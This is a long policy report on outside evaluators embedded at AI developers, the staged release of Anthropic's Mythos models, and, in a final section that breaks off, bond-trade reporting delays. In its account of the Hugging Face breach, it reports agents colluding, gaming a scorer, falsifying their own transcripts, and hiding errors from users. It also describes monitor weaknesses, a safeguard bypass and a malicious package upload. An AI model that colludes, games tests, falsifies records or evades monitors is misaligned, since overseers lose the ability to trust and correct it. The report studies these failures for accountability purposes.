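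The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals in Congress: H.R. 6356, a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to De Mooy, the draft combines independent audits with transparency rules and security testing. The Center for American Progress is more concerned with limiting the president. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It regards the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt to address some of these issues.

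The federal government currently relies on companies' promises. The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The secrecy of the federal framework also makes it harder for states to write good laws. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature faced votes on AI standards without seeing the federal rules. State lawmakers in that position can't tell whether an audit would repeat tests the NSA has already run or cover risks no federal agency has examined.

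## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already started letting outside assessors into their offices before they signed the White House Accord. These assessors, usually called embedded evaluators, work inside a developer for weeks or months.

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what frontier models can do, has done more of this work than anyone else. In June 2026, its access was still modest. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. By mid-October, METR had desks at Anthropic, and Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's findings.

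### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) on hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice in August, and the visits totaled six days.

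Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions both sides agreed on:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
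6. Did they work together?
7. Did the exercise itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed in July for any such investigation. OpenAI added the seventh, which is fair because many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

The agreement did not cover the questions a regulator would probably care about most: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The question about a wider pattern became more pressing in November, when California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI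 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The team could not query the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Apollo Research's standard, under which outsiders get whatever access the company's own evaluators have, would not have helped. Without the model, nobody could rerun the situation with small changes to find out what had triggered the agents' behavior.

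The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it relied on data that OpenAI supplied on request. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The team could learn little from such a sample about agents that used the same channels without attacking anyone. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

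The investigators then checked whether their set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from a separate copy of the message board and looked for the agents that had written them in the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Both datasets came from OpenAI, but a company that wanted to hide a group of agents would have had to remove their transcripts and their messages, and then deal with other agents' replies to them.

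The team had more trouble with the volume of material than with any missing data. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI to have AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt describing their results as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

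OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the visit. It allowed the investigators to publish thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, whereas the private report contained over a hundred. The investigators paraphrased others, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

Even on these terms, the investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise's automated scorer worked. They had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. Auditors usually worry that the company will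 doctor the records, but here the models were trying to do so. An auditor who relies on transcripts alone cannot be sure of detecting a very good forgery.

METR and Redwood had another project under way at OpenAI at the time. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, with access to its code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not disclose the redactions on their own. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

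### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

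The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Its signatories agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This wording allows either one, and an evaluator who runs a few tests on one model does a much smaller job than an auditor. CNBC notes that nobody had settled who would pay these outsiders, how much they would see or whom they would report to. A company could therefore keep its promise under the Accord and still fall well short of the pledges.

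Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and is to test models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

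A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratory it assesses. Accenture fails that test. If the joint group sells services built on Anthropic's Claude models, as such partnerships usually do, Accenture earns money when its customers believe Claude is safe. The revenue cap that other professions use would not address this conflict. Accenture might well stay under the cap, because it is so large that Anthropic's fees are presumably a small part of its income.

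### METR's proposal and Anthropic's three tiers

METR published its own proposal for alignment assessments on 14 October. An alignment assessment asks whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and how bad the consequences could plausibly be. METR wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Ideally, it wanted its researchers to have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

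Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day. Negotiations had been difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. It also relays a source's account that Anthropic had since become more open.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits, so METR has less than full white-box access.

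METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged information and architecture as the redaction categories, but other reports describe these only as limits on what METR sees.

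METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is now in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents.

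According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models must have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio isn't yet free to publish, and it is hard to see how Accenture is independent. So by Anthropic's standard, only METR, of the three, came close to qualifying in October.

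METR's main problem will probably be having too few people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks, which Anthropic cites as its model, have teams of resident examiners. Six people with an employee's access also have as many documents to read as an employee does. Three people had already struggled to read the records of one incident at OpenAI.

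### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

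The two accounts are compatible, since the researchers may have broken a rule about sensitive information by telling evaluators something the evaluators needed to know. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the researchers shared. But the effect on other employees hardly depends on whether it was fair. Evaluators learn where to look from employees, and an employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed will tend to avoid them all. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues at least gives its staff advance permission to talk to them.

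### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

On 5 November, METR published the results of an earlier project at Anthropic, an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had interviews with staff, data on training and computing power, and test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased models included three whose training had finished between July and October.

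METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR's estimate was 1.9. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), so access to those models mostly confirmed the published figure.

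The public cannot check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers must trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

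Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not dispute this. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He explained that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Those are decent reasons not to publish the evidence, but they aren't reasons to withhold it from a regulator or a second auditor.

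The missing evidence would help show whether Anthropic is following its own safety policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Cotra as saying that, on her reading of METR's report, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would report on where it stands against the policy. Until someone else sees the evidence, outsiders have to choose between METR's reading and Anthropic's.

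McCandlish also said that this study was separate from the embedded programme, so METR's October terms may not have applied to it. A better test of those terms will come when METR's resident team finds something commercially sensitive. If the terms let Anthropic remove only customer data, privileged information and architecture, it could not remove the causes of a speed-up just because they would interest a rival.

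### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. A year earlier, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. The new assessors are also meant to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to the announcement quoted by ITPro. OpenAI links the agreements to its commitments under the Accord.

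Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions during training advising future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

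METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trained a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Transluce, a research lab, will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

The table compares the METR and Redwood investigation of the breach with the later arrangements. It leaves out Faculty and Goodfire, whose announced terms are too vague to compare.

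| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (breach) | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six days | No end date reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Models and checkpoints | No queries to the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, without architecture | Selected public and unreleased models; queries to checkpoints | Relevant checkpoints from one training run | Selected public and unreleased models |
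| Code and data | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI | Internal systems, without customer data or privileged material | Relevant code, training data and training results | Training and test records from that run; monitoring records | Alignment tests, results and safety documents |
| Staff to interview | Nine researchers, after the team asked to speak to those investigating | Staff may share as with a colleague | Chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | Approved by OpenAI |
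| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Not reported | Not reported |
| Publication | Public report, with a statement on redactions | No veto; METR can criticise redactions | Two reports, which can explain the effect of redactions | Not reported | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Payment | None, apart from API credits | None, under METR's policy | Not reported | None, under METR's policy | Not reported |

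Anthropic's terms come fairly close to METR's October proposal on access to staff and internal systems and on openness about redactions. OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the proposal, which called for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run, so it would miss a problem that arose in a different run.

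OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would often have to take the stated reason on trust.

Under a more unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a scoring rule rewarded a model for hiding errors. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and the relevant records fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of safety reports, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the use of interview evidence, which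 auditors rely on when records are incomplete.

Access to the models is shallower than the word "embedded" suggests. OpenAI's published plans for Apollo and METR mention queries to checkpoints but not the activations or steering that Apollo had asked for. Goodfire is the only assessor whose announced job is to analyse model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing, though it may make the models safer.

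thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices as credible but argues that the access is nothing like an employee's. The assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. The three dismissed researchers agree that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised the access publicly. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge, and Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

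None of the four seems to have published findings by early December, but this is no reason for suspicion. Even if both had started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would last until 28 December and Apollo's four months until mid-March. Up to early November, METR's list of publications shows a summary of the summer's monitoring pilot at OpenAI and reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

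### Keeping secrets from rivals

Developers fear that people who work inside one laboratory will carry its secrets to another. During the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, the company took the traditional precautions of escorting the two researchers on site and having them use OpenAI devices that never left the building. An escort may discourage employees from speaking frankly, which is presumably why METR asked for private interviews.

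Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture is better targeted, because it withholds some of the information a rival would most like to have and barely hinders an evaluator who is studying the company's incidents or safety practices. It is more of a hindrance to an evaluator who wants to know why capabilities are improving. CNA cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that the details a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

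A stricter measure would bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Applied to whole organisations, it would have disrupted METR's work over the summer, because its study at Anthropic began on 12 August and Wijk and Cotra were back at OpenAI on 15 and 16 August. METR now has agreements with both companies. There are so few qualified evaluators that the rule would leave some laboratories without a good one. It would also make each evaluator depend even more on a single company's goodwill.

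A bar on individuals would be easier for METR to comply with, because it could keep separate teams for each company and require a waiting period before anyone moved between them. Cotra's description of the Anthropic study as the work of "some of my colleagues" suggests that METR already divides the work to some extent.

Keeping findings confidential can favour a developer. OpenAI received 61 pages on the weaknesses of its monitoring system, and its competitors got a summary. Another laboratory whose system has the same weaknesses may have to discover them for itself. Publishing every detail would help attackers too, but the evaluators could send other laboratories a fuller version once OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses.

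### Firms that choose their own examiners

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who examines them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI also sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. A company with that much choice could give the most agreeable evaluator the deepest access and assign each evaluator a topic on which the company expects to do well.

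Refusing payment doesn't fully solve this. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, but Wijk and colleagues write that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they admit that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, which a paid auditor might well have kept quiet about.

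Some evidence suggests that the pressure has limits. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. The finding was inconvenient for Anthropic because Amodei had called for a slower pace less than two months earlier and the company planned to sell shares to the public soon. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI because it thought it could do more good on its own, although OpenAI's attempt to buy it still makes it an odd choice of independent assessor.

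Outsiders can't see which evaluators OpenAI or Anthropic didn't invite, or which questions the companies removed before work began. Publishing the terms of each engagement, including requests the company refused, would reveal some of this. But a company could still pick whichever evaluator asked for the least, unless someone else made the appointment, as the European Commission can when it evaluates a model under the AI Act.

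## The staged release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic has chosen who can use its models as well as who can examine them. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to a few dozen organisations. It widened the group in June, but most security teams could not apply for access until October. European authorities spent months trying to get access, and for part of that time the US government barred all foreigners from using the newest version.

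### Why defenders went first

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

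Attackers could use the same ability to break into systems. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. If everyone had received the model on the same day, many attackers would have been ready before the defenders. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, its early-access programme, to give defenders time to repair their software first.

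The head start lasts only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have one within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It also wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Three security organisations, in a report cited by CyberScoop, think companies are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. A small firm with few engineers might gain only a longer list of unrepaired flaws from access to Mythos.

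Anthropic also delayed some information. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a hash of the details and promised to publish the details after the repair. Attackers learn nothing useful from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces staged release to 2019, when OpenAI published its model GPT-2 in stages, and notes that some people saw the restricted launch of Mythos as a publicity stunt. The launch did bring Anthropic publicity, but the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel also patched the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, which shows that the danger was real.

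### The order of access

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted in some areas. The public therefore got the model's general abilities on the same day as selected partners, who also got its hacking abilities.

Some of the dates below come from press reports. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access in June, although ENISA could not use the model until much later. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the access ENISA and the UK AI Security Institute had by September.

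| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before 7 April | Mythos Preview | Many of the first Glasswing partners |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 named partners and more than 40 unnamed organisations |
| By May | Mythos Preview | The UK AI Security Institute, for testing |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once each met the security requirements |
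| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 | No customers, after a US government directive |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations approved by the US government |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 | Business customers on Claude Enterprise plans, who receive the results of security scans but can't prompt the model |
| By 10 September | Mythos 5 | ENISA, without the newer Mythos 5.1; the UK institute reportedly lacked 5.1 too |
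| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's vetting |
| By mid-November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers of the October arrangement. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. It is open to individuals, and a decision is usually due in two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government and sets no target date for a decision.

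### What the early users gained

The 11 partners named in April were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase was the only bank. In June, Anthropic added organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had been poorly represented. Most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on that organisation could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is sensible if the aim is to prevent the worst attacks, but it puts local hospitals and small banks among the last to get access.

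Outsiders cannot fully list who was left out. Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so organisations in April, and it declined to name the 150 in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The unnamed organisations may have included competitors of JPMorganChase. A bank without access could not tell how many of its rivals had it.

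Early partners and other participants shared up to $100 million in usage credits. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, about 200 each. The count shows that they used the model heavily, but it includes flaws they had not yet fixed and doesn't measure their advantage over other firms. Measuring that would require comparing how many flaws each group repaired, how many break-ins it suffered or how much business it won.

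For shared software, the advantage of early access was probably modest, because everyone who installs an update benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a program. Firms outside Glasswing could also use Claude Security, a scanner that ran on a publicly available model. CyberScoop reports that users had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it in three weeks. Waiting also saved money. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for the newer model, about a third as much.

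Private software is different, because no outsider will repair a bank's own payment system. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also had more to gain than most, because they sell protection to others and could learn to use Mythos months before a smaller competitor could apply. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the company's work with partners to build the model into their products. Other sellers could register their interest. Early access could plausibly lead to a commercial advantage, but this is an inference from the order of access, not a measured gain in sales.

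RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded organisation has. Anthropic sets them. It published hardly any criteria in April, but quite detailed ones by autumn. For example, a small firm of security testers without the usual accreditations must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work. That is demanding but possible, and at least the firm knows what to prepare. An organisation that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

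Some of the criteria leave a lot to Anthropic's judgement. It considers an organisation's "legal and regulatory environment" and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access. An applicant may therefore be refused because of its government's powers, however secure its own computers are. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. If that body also chose the participants, the decision would no longer be made by a company that sells to many of them.

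### The June ban on foreign users

The US government's export-control directive of 12 June barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality immediately. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models were unaffected, so partners still using Mythos Preview could presumably continue.

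The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If those results are right, the ban kept little from foreign attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic, which ran the tests, wanted its product back on sale, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

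The ban lasted 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but it restored Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations and was still coordinating with the US government over its international partners. Foreign organisations therefore seem to have needed the government's informal approval even after the legal requirement ended. The review of applications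 for Specialized Access gives the government a similar role today.

### ENISA's wait

European officials were complaining before the June ban. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to secure access for ENISA, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, warned that selective distribution would "create a bottleneck for access to this power" and could harm Europe's technological independence. After the ban, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch".

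Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The Commission confirmed 104 days later that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The formal ban accounts for only 18 of those days. Later uncertainty over foreign access and disagreements over what ENISA could do with the model explain some of the rest. A source also told Agence Europe in early June that the EU and Anthropic still had to agree on a framework for secure access.

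ENISA can use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and it received a version that Anthropic had already replaced. In October, Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to the Specialized tier, which includes Mythos 5.1. ENISA may have gained the newer model that way, but it is unclear whether Anthropic counts it as a member.

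The UK institute tested the original Mythos months before ENISA did, and it helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. But the June directive had no exception for friendly governments, so its terms would also have cut off the institute's non-American staff. According to a report based on one unnamed source, the institute later did not get access to Mythos 5.1. If the report is accurate, early access and a good working relationship did not guarantee access to the next version.

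OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week after releasing it on 3 September. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the two had presumably settled the terms and security arrangements earlier. OpenAI was also releasing Astra anyway, whereas Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. OpenAI's example therefore shows that a developer can give a European agency quick access to a powerful model, but not that Anthropic could have done so as easily. ENISA still got access to Astra too late for its findings to change the launch.

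ENISA's access to Mythos was voluntary. A Commission spokesman had told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission would obtain Mythos "if needed" once its powers under the AI Act began in August, but the Commission has not said whether that pressure led to the agreement. ENISA is an advisory agency, so it can't fine a developer or keep a model off the market.

If the Commission formally ordered Anthropic to let European experts evaluate Mythos, and the US government then reimposed its ban on foreign users, Anthropic would have to break one government's rules to obey the other's. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform could address Anthropic's concerns about leaks, but it would not protect European evaluators from a new American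 ban.

### Use of Mythos is not access to its internals

None of the organisations in the table is known to have had access to Mythos's weights or activations. Glasswing partners use the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud service, and users in every October tier use it through Anthropic's products, the API or another company's platform. Approved users face fewer safeguards than ordinary customers but still have only black-box access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Mythos to their cloud customers, so the weights are presumably on their machines, but hosting a model doesn't give a company the right to study it.

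Government testers had a more suitable role but, as far as anyone has disclosed, no deeper access to the model. The UK institute tested the original model and Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI, its American counterpart, tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them in June. Anthropic has since promised US agencies earlier access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work beside the testers, and computing power, but it has not mentioned weights or activations. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. METR's access as an embedded evaluator goes further, but it came later and through a separate arrangement.

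Black-box access is enough for much of what ENISA needs to know, such as whether Mythos can break into a particular kind of European system. It would be less useful for investigating the model's own behaviour. During a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Anthropic published an assessment of this and similar incidents the day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access. ENISA could try to provoke the same behaviour with its own prompts, but investigators would need the original transcripts, and preferably the activations, to find out why it happened. Black-box access provides neither.

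An evaluator with ordinary access may also reveal to the developer what it is looking for. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A supervisor has good reason to keep its test questions private, even if this monitoring makes sense for customers who might be planning an attack. Unless ENISA negotiated an exception, Anthropic could learn more about ENISA's methods than ENISA learns about Mythos's internals.

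## Bond and swap trades: the regulator sees first, the public later

The rules for bond and derivatives trading give some firms a head start, as the staged release of Mythos did, though for a more ordinary reason. A dealer that has just bought many bonds may lose money if everyone learns of the purchase before the dealer can resell them. But other investors need recent prices to tell whether they are getting a fair one.

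Regulators often handle this conflict with deferred publication, in which they see a trade at once and the public sees it after a set delay. They can also publish the trade immediately but mask its size. The United States and the European Union combine the two methods in very different proportions.

### Why a dealer wants time

Companies borrow money by issuing bonds, which investors can then resell. Most of these sales go through dealers, usually banks and brokers, which buy from one client and later sell to others. If a pension fund wants to sell corporate bonds with a par value (the amount the company will eventually repay) of $25 million, a dealer might pay 98 cents on the dollar. The dealer hopes to resell the bonds at 98.25 cents, for a profit of $62,500, but finding enough buyers may take days.

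If other investors learn what the dealer is holding, they can wait for it to cut its price. Traders can also sell the bond short, which means borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. If the price drops to 97.5 before the dealer has resold anything, the dealer loses $125,000 instead of making the profit it expected. A dealer that foresees this will offer the pension fund less, or refuse to buy all the bonds at once. One argument for delay is therefore that it helps the client, because a dealer facing less risk can pay a better price.

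### A $25 million bond trade

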